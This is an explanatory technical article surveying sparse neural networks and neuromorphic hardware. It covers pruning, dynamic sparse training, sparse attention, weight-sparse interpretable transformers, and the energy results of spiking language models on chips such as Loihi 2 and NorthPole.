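Generating long answers doesn't add to pretraining compute, and each answer uses very little by comparison. Leaving attention aside, V4-Pro needs about 98 billion FLOP per token, so an answer of 384,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Pretraining took at least 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as about 250 million such answers. A popular service could generate that many, but someone with a single hard problem needs only one answer, or a few hundred attempts at it. Sparse attention reduces the compute each attempt takes, so a model can do more for anyone willing to pay for long answers, even though its training compute stays the same.

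## Sparse weights and networks wired as graphs

Sparse attention limits which tokens exchange information but leaves the model's weight matrices full. Another family of designs removes connections inside the network itself.

A neural network is a kind of graph whose nodes are units that each hold a number. Each link multiplies one unit's number by a weight and passes the result to a unit in the next layer. A weight matrix with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs describes 100 million links. Fixing a weight at zero removes its link, and the share of links that remains is the network's density.

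A mixture-of-experts model skips most of its experts for each token, but it saves no memory because the next token may need different ones. Each expert is also a full block of weights. A sparsely wired network lacks the same connections for every token, and the remaining ones may be scattered anywhere in the weight matrix. In principle, a network at 5% density needs a twentieth of the arithmetic and a twentieth of the memory of a dense one.

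Brains are sparsely wired. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) puts the human brain at about 80 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion connections. Each neuron therefore has somewhat over 1,000 connections on average, out of a possible 80 billion.

### Pruning and lottery tickets

The oldest way to get a sparse network is pruning, which means training a dense network and then removing some of its weights. In 1990 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla used second derivatives to estimate how much the loss would rise without each weight, then removed the weights that mattered least. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. This shrank AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. SparseGPT, a method from 2023, removes about half the weights of language models with up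 to 175 billion parameters in a single pass, with little loss of quality and no retraining.

Pruning doesn't reduce the compute used in training, because the dense model has to be trained first. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found a hint that this might be avoidable. They trained a small image network, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to the values they had before training, and trained again. After several rounds of this, networks with 10–20% of the original weights, and sometimes fewer, still learned as quickly and as well as the full network. Networks with the same connections did worse when they started from new random values.

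Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network contains a small subnetwork whose starting values happen to suit it, and that this subnetwork could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone. Finding it beforehand is difficult. If each round of training and pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, getting down to about a tenth takes ten rounds, and a GPU that also multiplies by the zeros does the work of eleven full training runs instead of one. For larger networks, Frankle and colleagues also had to reset the weights to their values from early in training, because the original starting values no longer worked.

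### Rewiring during training

Dynamic sparse training keeps the network sparse from the start and searches for good wiring as it learns. The two best-known versions are SET, published by Decebal Mocanu and colleagues in 2018, and RigL, published by Utku Evci and colleagues at Google in 2020. Both follow the same loop:

1. Choose links at random up to the target density and train only those.
2. At regular intervals, remove the active links with the smallest weights.
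3. Add the same number of new links. SET chooses them at random. RigL chooses the missing links with the largest gradients, where a new weight would reduce the loss fastest.
4. Continue training with the new wiring, then return to step 2.

A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs at 5% density has 5 million links. If training replaces a fifth of them every 100 steps, each update swaps 1 million links. Over 20,000 steps, random regrowth would try most of the 100 million possible links at least once, although the layer never holds more than 5 million. RigL instead uses gradients to choose which links to add, but computing gradients for missing links requires a dense backward pass on each update step.

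Both methods worked well on images but did badly on language models. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found that the loss jumped after every rewiring, and they traced the jumps to Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam changes each weight by roughly

α × m / √v

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradients and v is a running average of their squares. For a weight with a long history, the gradients partly cancel out in m, so the change is usually smaller than α. A new link starts with both averages at zero. After its first gradient g, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g², so the link changes by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times α, however small the gradient was. A million links taking such steps at once disturb the whole network.

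Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SMET, gives each new link its own step counter so that Adam corrects for the link's short history. It also raises the link's learning rate gradually over ten steps, and raises the overall learning rate as the network gets sparser. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) for a 350-million-parameter model trained on 2.6 billion tokens.

| Method | 50% of links kept | 30% | 20% | 10% |
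|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wiring, never changed | 22.9 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 27.4 |
| SET | 24.7 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| RigL | 25.8 | 27.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| SMET | 21.6 | 22.9 | 23.9 | 25.9 |

SET and RigL, which search for better links without the remedy, did worse than fixed wiring. SMET beat fixed wiring at every density, but perplexity still rose steadily as density fell.

SMET also stores gradients and optimiser averages only for active links. Wojdyla counts 16 bytes per parameter, of which these take 10. At 10% density, the memory for them falls to about a tenth, plus some space to record which links exist.

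Sparse wiring may also help when developers run short of fresh text. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained 500 models on up to 16 passes over the same text and fitted a formula for what repetition is worth:

effective text = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of extra passes, and R* is a constant that sets how soon repetition stops helping. R* was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 for half-sparse models, which have half their links removed. By this formula, 16 passes over the same text are worth one pass over about 5.3 times as much fresh text for a dense model, and 7.1 times as much for a half-sparse one. Repeated text seemed to hurt mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones, so the two kinds of sparsity may have opposite effects on how well a model learns from repeated text.

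### Why scattered zeros help little on a GPU

In theory, a layer at 5% density is twenty times smaller and twenty times faster than a dense one, but the actual gains on GPUs are much lower.

Part of the loss is in storage. A dense 10,000 × 10,000 layer takes up 200 MB at two bytes per weight. At 5% density, 5 million weights remain, but their positions must be stored too. A two-byte column index brings each weight to four bytes, so the layer takes up 20 MB, a tenfold reduction even though the number of weights fell twentyfold. Marking where each row begins adds only about 40 KB.

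The effect on speed is worse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, explains that a modern GPU multiplies matrices in tiles of up to 128 × 256 numbers. Circuits called tensor cores do the multiplying, and other hardware copies whole tiles to them from memory. At 5% density, a tile of that size holds about 1,600 nonzero weights scattered among more than 31,000 zeros. Almost no tile is empty, so the chip can skip almost none. It must either process all the zeros or handle the nonzero weights one by one without the tensor cores.

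On NVIDIA's H100, the tensor cores reach 989 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the rest of the chip reaches about 60 trillion. If a twentieth of a layer's weights are nonzero, the slower cores can skip the zeros and do a twentieth of the arithmetic, but at about a sixteenth of the speed, so the layer would run at most 1.2 times as fast. Irregular memory access removes that gain. Gao and colleagues found that the slower cores finished sooner only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

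They also argue that no chip can fully remove the penalty. Sending any weight to any arithmetic circuit takes wiring, which occupies area that a dense chip would use for more arithmetic circuits. This limits a chip's speed per square millimetre. If most of the weights are zero, though, a specialised chip could still finish sooner.

Some hardware already exploits sparsity, usually by restricting where the zeros may fall:

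- NVIDIA's recent chips can skip zeros if at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. This can at most double the speed of matrix multiplication, and Gao and colleagues usually measured less.
- Removing weights in square blocks keeps the remaining ones together. With blocks of 64 × 64, Xiao and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model ran 1.3 times as fast with 70% of its weights removed and 1.6 times as fast with 95% removed. Large blocks also cost some quality. At 10% density, blocks of 32 raised perplexity by about one point.
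- Cerebras's wafer-sized processor gives each core its own memory and can skip individual zeros wherever they fall. In 2024 Abhinav Agarwalla and colleagues, working with Cerebras, reported that sparse training on it sped up almost as much as theory predicts.
- Extropic, a start-up, builds a chip called Z1 in which each unit has only 16 adjustable links. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes sparse, transformer-like models for it and puts their energy efficiency at more than 100 times that of GPUs. The figure is the company's own, and the company is studying designs in which GPUs or similar chips still do part of the work.

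Neuromorphic chips also skip absent links, but they add a different way of signalling between units.

For now, most developers have GPUs, and on GPUs scattered sparsity saves memory at best. This also complicates FLOP counting. Wu and colleagues report training compute both for the nonzero weights alone and for every weight in the matrix. At 60% sparsity, the second figure is two and a half times the first and closer to the number of operations a GPU performs.

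### Attention along a sparse graph

Attention can also be wired as a graph, with tokens as the nodes. An expander graph lies between full attention and a sliding window. Each node has only a few links, but they are spread so that every group of nodes has many links to the rest. The number of steps information needs to cross the graph therefore grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

If each of a million tokens had eight random links, the network would have 4 million pairs instead of the 5 × 10¹¹ in full attention, and information could pass between almost any two tokens in about eight or nine layers. The sliding window of 2,048 tokens described earlier needs about 500 layers to cover the same distance.

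Google's BigBird, from 2020, combined a window, random links, and a few global tokens linked to all the others. Its base version had a little over 100 million parameters and could read 4,096 tokens. It beat RoBERTa, a full-attention model of similar size, at answering questions about long documents. RoBERTa was limited to 512 tokens and couldn't process a whole document, so the comparison mostly shows the value of reading more text. Exphormer, published by Hamed Shirzad and colleagues in 2023, is closer to a direct test of sparse against full attention. It uses expander links to process data that are already graphs, such as molecules, and it matched or beat full-attention models on several benchmarks. Most of its models had well under a million parameters.

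The large language models of 2026 choose their links differently from an expander, whose links don't depend on the text. In an expander, a fact from an unlinked token has to pass through several other tokens, each of which must fit it into its vector alongside everything else. DeepSeek's indexer selects the distant tokens that look relevant so that the model can read them directly, which is probably better for exact recall.

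### Brain-inspired wiring rules

Cannistraci-Hebb training decides where to add links using only the network's pattern of connections, whereas RigL uses gradients. It is named after Carlo Vittorio Cannistraci, who studies networks at Tsinghua University, and the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose 1949 theory is often summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together". The idea is that units in the same tightly connected group tend to be active together, so a missing link within such a group is a good one to add.

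Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks*, score each missing link between units u and v by looking at the units on paths of three links that join them:

score(u, v) = Σ (1 + links inside the group) / (1 + links outside it)

The sum runs over those intermediate units, which together form the "group". An intermediate unit with three links inside the group and one outside adds 4/2 = 2 to the score. One with no inside links and four outside adds only 1/5. The method then samples new links at random, favouring those with high scores. An earlier version always took the highest-scoring links and got stuck removing and restoring the same ones.

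The earlier version also had to trace every path separately, which made it too slow for large models. The new score needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. The starting wiring also imitates the brain, with each unit linked mainly to units at nearby positions in the previous layer. A single setting controls how many links go farther away.

The results are strongest on small tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a simple network with 1% of its links classified 70.0% of images correctly, compared with 62.9% for the fully connected version. This is a modest achievement, because simple networks without image-specific layers do poorly on this test. Small sparse language models did worse than dense ones. With 30% of its links, a 60-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 28.1, compared with 26.6 for the dense model. At 130 million parameters, the figures were 20.1 and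 19.3. With 5% of their links, the two models did much worse, with perplexities of 36.5 and 26.5.

RigL did far worse in these tests, with a perplexity of 40.0 for the 60-million-parameter model at 30% density. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to 16-bit arithmetic, which makes the gradients of missing links too imprecise to guide the search. Developers increasingly train in low precision, so a rule that doesn't use gradients has a practical advantage. *Cannistraci-Hebb Training on Ultra-Sparse Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) extends the rule to networks that communicate by spikes.

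### The Dragon Hatchling

Dragon Hatchling, or BDH, is a language model that Pathway, a company in Palo Alto, designed as a graph of neurons. Kosowski and colleagues describe two sets of links between the neurons. The first set stays fixed after training, as in an ordinary neural network. The second changes while the model reads and serves as its memory of the text. When one neuron's activity comes before another's, the link between them grows by the product of the two activities. This memory is a running sum of the same kind as in Kimi K3's linear attention.

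The GPU version of BDH uses dense weight matrices, and its sparsity is in the activity rather than the wiring. Only about 5% of the units in a key vector are nonzero at any moment. A 25-million-parameter model has 32,768 units, so a full matrix of the connections between them would have more than a billion entries. BDH instead multiplies together narrow matrices of size 32,768 × 256, three of which account for almost all of the parameters.

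Kosowski and colleagues trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and compared them with transformers in the style of GPT-2, a model from 2019, using the same data and the same number of parameters. BDH did about as well, and on a translation task an extended version matched the transformer at every size they tried. But BDH can need more arithmetic than a transformer with the same number of parameters, because all its layers share the same matrices. A ten-layer BDH model can use each parameter ten times per token, while a transformer uses it once. Skipping the inactive units would remove much of that extra work, but the simple implementation doesn't skip them. GPT-2 is also a weaker baseline than current transformers.

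In August 2026 Pathway reported results for a successor, BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters. Pathway's *The Post-Transformer era starts here* gives a score of 29.5%, at a cost of $0.0007 per task, on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. BDH-CQ also solved 97.4% of a set of very hard sudokus without writing out intermediate steps. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, replicated the ARC-AGI-1 results.

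The score is high for such a small model, but the cost comparison is skewed in its favor. According to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*, ChatGPT scored higher at a greater cost. Pathway calculated its own cost from hardware time, while the costs of other systems come from a public leaderboard and may reflect the retail prices of general-purpose models, which have to cover much more than chip time. Neither test measures how well the model handles language, so the results don't show that the design would scale to a general assistant.

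### Sparse models that people can read

OpenAI made weights sparse for another reason, to make models easier to understand. In a dense model, one unit often takes part in many unrelated calculations. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. If each unit has only a few links, spreading a concept out is harder, so training favors keeping it in one place.

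Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The networks started dense and became sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand ended up nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

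The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 links, few enough to trace by hand. In the first layer, one unit activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Freezing everything outside the circuit at its average value left the model's performance on the task intact, but disabling the circuit ruined it.

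Another circuit tracks whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that dense models use the same method.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because GPUs process the zeros anyway, and partly because the training method leaves many units permanently inactive. They expect that such models will probably never reach the frontier, and they have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

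They propose two ways around this. One is to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in larger dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a learned translation between the two. In an early test, changing the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" unit and translating that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

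### The largest matches with dense models

The quality gap between sparse and dense language models narrows as the models grow. At one billion parameters, two groups have trained sparse models from scratch to about the same quality as dense ones. Zhang and colleagues' model, with 30% of its connections, had a perplexity of 14.53, compared with 14.62 for the dense version. SET did worse at the same density, with 16.37. Xiao and colleagues' model scored 15.61 against 15.56 on a different dataset, but they don't state how many connections it kept for this comparison. The differences in loss are 0.006 and 0.003, small enough to count as ties.

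The evidence above that size is less direct. Wu and colleagues checked their formula against models with up to 7.7 billion weights, counting zeros, and it predicts that sparse training can match the best dense model with 8 to 10 times fewer FLOP. That figure appears to include only nonzero weights. In their example with 1.3 billion tokens of unique text, 60% of the sparse model's weights are zeros, and including them would reduce the saving in FLOP from about eightfold to about threefold. Their predictions for 130 billion tokens of unique text go far beyond the most they tested, 2.6 billion.

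Agarwalla and colleagues removed up to 70% of the weights from a larger model, Llama 2 7B, and trained it further. After they fine-tuned it for particular tasks, it recovered its full accuracy on them. But they started with a finished dense model, so their method did not avoid the compute needed for dense training.

Even the billion-parameter runs were very small. Xiao and colleagues used 13 billion tokens, so the dense version took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took at least 120,000 times as much compute, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 1,000 times as many tokens. A sparse model might still match a dense one over a run that long, but nobody has published a test, and there is little reason to pay for one on GPUs.

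## Neuromorphic chips and spiking networks

Scattered zeros save little on a GPU because it fetches weights in whole tiles, from memory outside the processor. Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the nervous system, avoid both problems. They place a small block of memory beside each arithmetic core, so weights travel only a short distance. Their circuits also compute only when a signal, called a spike, arrives, so a silent neuron causes almost no work in the neurons it feeds.

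A machine can keep memory close to its processors without using spikes, and a network can use spikes without special hardware. IBM's NorthPole keeps memory close but runs ordinary networks, while several recent "spiking" language models have run only on GPUs. Most of the gains measured on language models come from nearby memory or more efficient attention, while the gains from spikes are mostly calculated rather than measured.

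### A neuron that adds until it fires

The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It stores one number, the membrane potential v, named after the voltage across a nerve cell's outer wall. At each time step the potential leaks a little and then takes in new input:

v ← λv + x

Here x is the input at that step, and λ, a number below 1, sets how much of the old potential remains. When v reaches a threshold θ, the neuron sends a spike and v resets to zero. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also gives a softer rule that subtracts θ from v instead, so any excess carries over.

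The table follows two neurons with λ = 0.9 and θ = 1.

| Step | v with an input of 0.4 | Spike | v with an input of 0.05 | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | no | 0.05 | no |
| 2 | 0.76 | no | 0.10 | no |
| 3 | 1.08 | yes | 0.14 | no |
| 4 | 0.40 | no | 0.17 | no |
| 5 | 0.76 | no | 0.20 | no |
| 6 | 1.08 | yes | 0.23 | no |

The neuron with the stronger input fires every third step. The other neuron's potential approaches 0.5 without reaching the threshold, so that neuron never fires, however long the input lasts.

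Plain spikes are all the same size, so a neuron that receives one through a link of weight w adds w to its potential, whereas an ordinary network would multiply w by the sender's activation. The drawback is that sending a number takes time. If each spike counts as one, the value 200 needs 200 time steps. Pan and colleagues shorten this by letting successive steps stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so 200 takes eight steps and three spikes.

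### What silence saves

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, estimate the energy of a spiking layer from its firing rate R, the share of time steps in which a neuron fires:

dense energy = links × 4.6 pJ

spiking energy = links × T × R × 0.9 pJ

T is the number of time steps, and the two constants are the energy of a 32-bit multiply-add and a 32-bit addition on an old 45-nanometre chip. A dense layer with a million links uses 4.6 microjoules. A spiking layer with as many links, one time step and a firing rate of 10% uses 0.09 microjoules, about fifty times less. With eight steps and a firing rate of 22% it uses 1.6 microjoules, and with fifteen steps and a firing rate of 50% it uses 6.8, more than the dense layer. Spiking saves energy on arithmetic only while a neuron sends fewer than about five spikes per value.

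The dense layer can also save energy by using lower-precision numbers. The same group estimates that, on a fixed workload, an ordinary version of Llama 2 7B with 6-bit numbers uses 8.94 joules, and a spiking version with 63 time steps and a firing rate of one half uses 9.18.

This formula covers only arithmetic, but a real chip also has to send each spike to other cores as a message. Suppose a message takes 16 bits, mostly for the address. The simplest spike code that Xu and colleagues tried sent about 7.5 spikes for each 4-bit value in the attention layers, so the chip would move about 120 bits where an ordinary chip moves four. Their better code allows negative spikes and sends 1.8 per value, which is still about 29 bits.

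In their survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) conclude that routing energy rises with the spike rate, which reduces the advantage, and that translating a dense network into spikes adds overhead. They find the most reliable savings in always-on sensors, where little happens most of the time. Speck, a chip that combines a vision sensor with a spiking processor, draws 0.42 milliwatts at rest and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical tasks. A language model has no such quiet periods, because every token it writes requires computation in every layer.

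### From TrueNorth to NorthPole

| Machine | Maker | Signals | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (2014) | IBM | plain spikes | 1 million neurons, 256 million links | low-power recognition of images and sounds |
| Loihi 2 (2021) | Intel | spikes that can carry a number | 120 cores, up to about 1 million neurons | research on programmable neurons |
| Hala Point (2024) | Intel | as Loihi 2 | 1,152 chips, 1 billion neurons, 128 billion links | the same research at large scale |
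| SpiNNaker 2 | Dresden and Manchester universities | spikes and ordinary numbers | 152 small processors per chip | brain simulation and mixed networks |
| NorthPole (2023) | IBM | ordinary 2-, 4- and 8-bit numbers | 256 cores, 224 MB of memory | running finished networks |

TrueNorth drew around 70 milliwatts, but its neurons and weights were too simple for most modern networks. Loihi 2 is much more flexible. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* that each neuron runs a short program written by the user, with 8-bit weights and messages of up to 32 bits. The cores run independently within each time step, then wait for one another before starting the next. Hala Point, Intel's largest system built from these chips, has fewer than a twelfth as many connections between neurons as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has parameters.

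Dharmendra Modha led the IBM teams behind both TrueNorth and NorthPole. NorthPole does not use spikes, but like TrueNorth it keeps memory close to the processing units. Its cores can read their memory at 13 terabytes a second, against 8 for a B200, although IBM used a much older 12-nanometre process. Reading all of NorthPole's memory takes about 17 microseconds, against 24 milliseconds for a B200, which has more than 800 times as much memory.

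### A small language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues ran a 370-million-parameter language model on Loihi 2. Each of its weights is −c, 0 or c, so the chip can subtract, skip or add where a GPU would multiply. The model has a fixed-size state instead of attention, much like the state in Kimi K3's linear attention. Each Loihi 2 chip holds one of the model's 24 blocks. The chips skip messages that are zero, but they send one another 16-bit numbers, so this is hardly a spiking network in the older sense.

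The baselines were the Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt NVIDIA module for robots and cameras, and an H100 data-centre GPU. In every case the model generated text for a single user.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second (1,000-token text) | Joules per token (1,000) | Joules per token (16,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free 370M, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama-style 400M, Jetson | 14.9 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
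| Qwen 500M, Jetson | 14.0 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| MatMul-free 370M, H100 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Transformer 370M, H100 | 22.9 | 5.6 | 8.2 |

Loihi 2 is almost three times as fast as the Jetson and uses a little over half the energy. Its lead grows on longer texts because of the model rather than the chip, since the model's speed does not fall with length on the H100 either. The Jetson ran its models in 16-bit arithmetic, and lower precision would probably have narrowed the gap.

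The H100 figures mainly reflect how inefficiently a large GPU serves a single user. The H100 uses only 0.9 millijoules per token when it processes a 16,000-token prompt with the same model, while Loihi 2 uses 3.7.

Scaling up also reduced efficiency. From tests of one block on one chip, Abreu and colleagues estimated that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per token, but they measured 405 millijoules with all 24 blocks. Speed fell from 71 tokens a second to 41.5, partly because of traffic between chips, and the implied power rose from about 4 watts to 17. They expect further work to bring energy use per token closer to the estimate. The measurement also excludes the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, and the latter would need seven more chips.

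Models of this size perform poorly. On six tests of common sense and simple science, the model averaged 39.6%, a transformer of the same size 41.1% and Qwen's 500-million-parameter model 51.1%. One of the tests, Winogrande, offers two answers per question, so the first two models' scores of just under 50% were no better than guessing.

### SpikingBrain

SpikingBrain, written mostly by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses models about twenty times larger. It starts with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, replaces its attention with a mixture of linear attention and 4,096-token windows, and trains it on 150 billion more tokens, under 1% of the 18 trillion that Qwen2.5 had already seen. It builds a second model, with 76 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, by copying the feed-forward networks into experts.

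Their neuron has no leak and no time steps during training. It adds up its whole input x at once and computes

spike count = round(x / θ), with θ = (average size of the inputs) / k

If the average size is 0.6 and k is 3, θ is 0.6/3 = 0.2, and an input of 1.0 gives a count of 5. In binary that is 101, so a neuromorphic chip could send it as two spikes over three time steps, while a GPU uses the integer 5. Raising k makes the counts finer and the spikes more frequent. Raising it from 2 to 4 increased average test scores from 67.4% to 69.4% and cut the share of time steps without a spike from 73% to 66%.

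At k = 3, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 1.13 spikes per value on average. Multiplying by the energy of an 8-bit addition gives 0.034 picojoules, 85% less than an 8-bit multiply-add and 98% less than a 16-bit one. No neuromorphic chip has run the model, and these percentages leave out the energy used to move the weights, which on a GPU far exceeds that of the arithmetic. A chip can skip reading a weight only if the neuron that would use it sends no spikes, and just 18.4% of SpikingBrain's neurons send none. Pan and colleagues note that memory delivers weights in blocks, so one active neuron can force the chip to read a silent neighbour's weights too.

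On 32 H100 GPUs, the model produced the first token of its answer to a million-token prompt 26.5 times faster than Qwen2.5 did. Spikes did not contribute to this speedup. In tests on a smaller model, the new attention alone cut the time to the first token on a 128,000-token prompt from 12.6 seconds to 4.7. Adding spike coding changed neither time, because a GPU handles spike counts as ordinary integers.

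Changing the attention mechanism lowers quality somewhat. On the knowledge test MMLU, the converted 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for the original, and the larger model scored 73.6%. Switching on spike coding lowered the average over seven tests by another one to two points.

A successor from April 2026 came closer to matching the model it was converted from. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes converting Qwen3-4B in under 7,000 hours of A100 time, including a version that also reads images, while keeping more than 95% of its score on general tests. In simulation, a circuit for the spike-coded arithmetic needed 46.5% less power than an 8-bit design at the same clock speed, well short of the 85% saving that the earlier model's operation counts suggested.

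### The spike-driven model of April 2026

Xu and colleagues converted trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, replacing every matrix multiplication with spikes. The conversion needs no further training. Before turning activations into spike counts, it rotates each vector to spread rounding errors evenly, so they don't concentrate in the few numbers the model relies on most.

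The energy figures are again estimates from counting operations. For Llama 2 7B, the estimate is 0.67 joules for the spiking version and 3.97 joules for an ordinary 4-bit version. The number of operations differs by only about 15%. The rest of the gap comes from assuming that an addition takes a fifth of the energy of a multiply-add.

Results on Llama 3 8B show what happens when the model has to be accurate. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA contains factual questions.

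| Version of Llama 3 8B | Estimated joules | GSM8K (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.7 | 48.6 | 71.6 |
| Spiking, 4-bit weights, 8 time steps | 0.75 | 18.8 | 49.3 |
| Spiking, 4-bit weights, 16 time steps | 1.5 | 31.8 | 60.4 |
| Spiking, 6-bit weights, 32 time steps | 4.6 | 46.6 | 70.3 |

The lowest-energy version uses about a sixth of the energy of an ordinary 4-bit model (4.6 joules), but its mathematics score is less than half the original's. The most accurate version nearly matches the original and uses a little under half the energy of an ordinary 6-bit model (10.3 joules). The low-energy versions do much better on multiple-choice tests of common sense, so headline comparisons based on those tests make the method look better than it is.

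### NorthPole without spikes

NorthPole has the strongest measured results, and it achieves them through memory placement alone. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) describes a server whose sixteen cards run a 3-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights. Each card holds part of the network and passes only a small vector to the next. The server generates 28,356 tokens per second across all users and takes less than a millisecond per token for each user. Together the cards draw 672 watts, or 24 millijoules per token, and the model is almost as accurate as its full-precision version.

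IBM reported in 2024 that this server produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as the GPU with the lowest latency in its comparison. GPUs respond fastest when they serve few users, so a comparison at full load would show a smaller advantage.

The advantage shrinks as the model grows. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 84 cards, which can hold KV caches for 28 users at 2,048 tokens each. Each user waits 2.8 milliseconds per token. A rack of 288 cards holds three copies and draws 30 kilowatts, or about one joule per token, roughly seventeen times as much as the 3-billion model uses on the same rack. Idle cards probably explain part of the increase, since 28 tokens moving through a line of more than 80 stages leave at least two thirds of the stages idle.

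On paper, a single B200 could do the same job. To write one token for each of 28 users, it would have to read 16 GB of weights and 7.5 GB of caches, which takes 2.9 milliseconds at its peak bandwidth, though it would not reach that bandwidth in practice. A B200 draws about a kilowatt, while 84 NorthPole cards at up to 55 watts each can draw over four. The B200 is also made with a much newer manufacturing process, so the comparison is more useful for choosing which machine to buy than for judging which design is better.

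### What keeps the approach from the frontier

Training is the first difficulty. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the backward pass gets no useful gradient from it. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient, which keeps the jump in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth ramp in the backward pass. This works, but training has to run the network through all its time steps and store every neuron's potential at each one, so eight steps take about eight times the arithmetic and activation memory of one. Each step also depends on the one before, which makes poor use of GPUs because they get their speed from doing many calculations at once.

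SpikeGPT, a 2023 model trained with spikes, had 216 million parameters. Everyone who has built a much larger spiking model has either dropped the time steps during training, as Pan and colleagues did, or converted a finished model, as Xu and colleagues did. These models are trained as ordinary networks on ordinary GPUs, and spikes are added only at the end. Their training FLOP therefore count in the usual way.

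Memory is harder to get around. A whole NorthPole rack holds 65 GB, a third of what one B200 has. Running gpt-oss-120b takes 440 NorthPole cards in two racks, although at 4 bits per weight the model would fit easily on one B200. At the same ratio of cards to model size, Kimi K3 would need about 10,000 cards. The memory placed beside a chip's arithmetic circuits, called SRAM, uses six transistors per bit and has barely shrunk in recent manufacturing generations, so newer factories alone won't solve this.

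The software is also at an early stage. To put their model on Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to write the program for each kind of neuron by hand. A neuron on the chip can read only its own state, so adding up the squares of a layer's activations, which takes one line of code on a GPU, requires extra neurons that collect messages from all the others. The chip has no sigmoid or square root, so the team built both from small tables of stored values.

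*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review from Argonne National Laboratory, defends neuromorphic hardware for devices that serve one user. It argues that neuromorphic engineers should stop competing on the energy efficiency of arithmetic, which chip companies already improve quickly. Language models on GPUs now use less energy per word than a person talking, but only when the GPUs serve many users together. The review models the energy per token for b users as (mb + k)/b, where m is the energy each user adds and k is the energy needed to load the weights, which all users share. If k is ten times m, each token takes 11m with one user and 1.1m with a hundred. A robot or a hearing aid has one user, so it can't spread k across many. Putting memory beside the arithmetic circuits reduces k, so such a device would use little more energy per token than a system serving many users.

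That is a good reason to expect neuromorphic chips in small devices, and the Loihi 2 result is consistent with it. The reason applies less to data centres, which already have enough users. Olin-Ammentorp also sees the most promise in learning on the device and in dense, cheap memory built into the processor, but current chips have little such memory. Patel and Singh, writing from a chip-design perspective, similarly judge neuromorphic computing promising but not ready for production at frontier scale.

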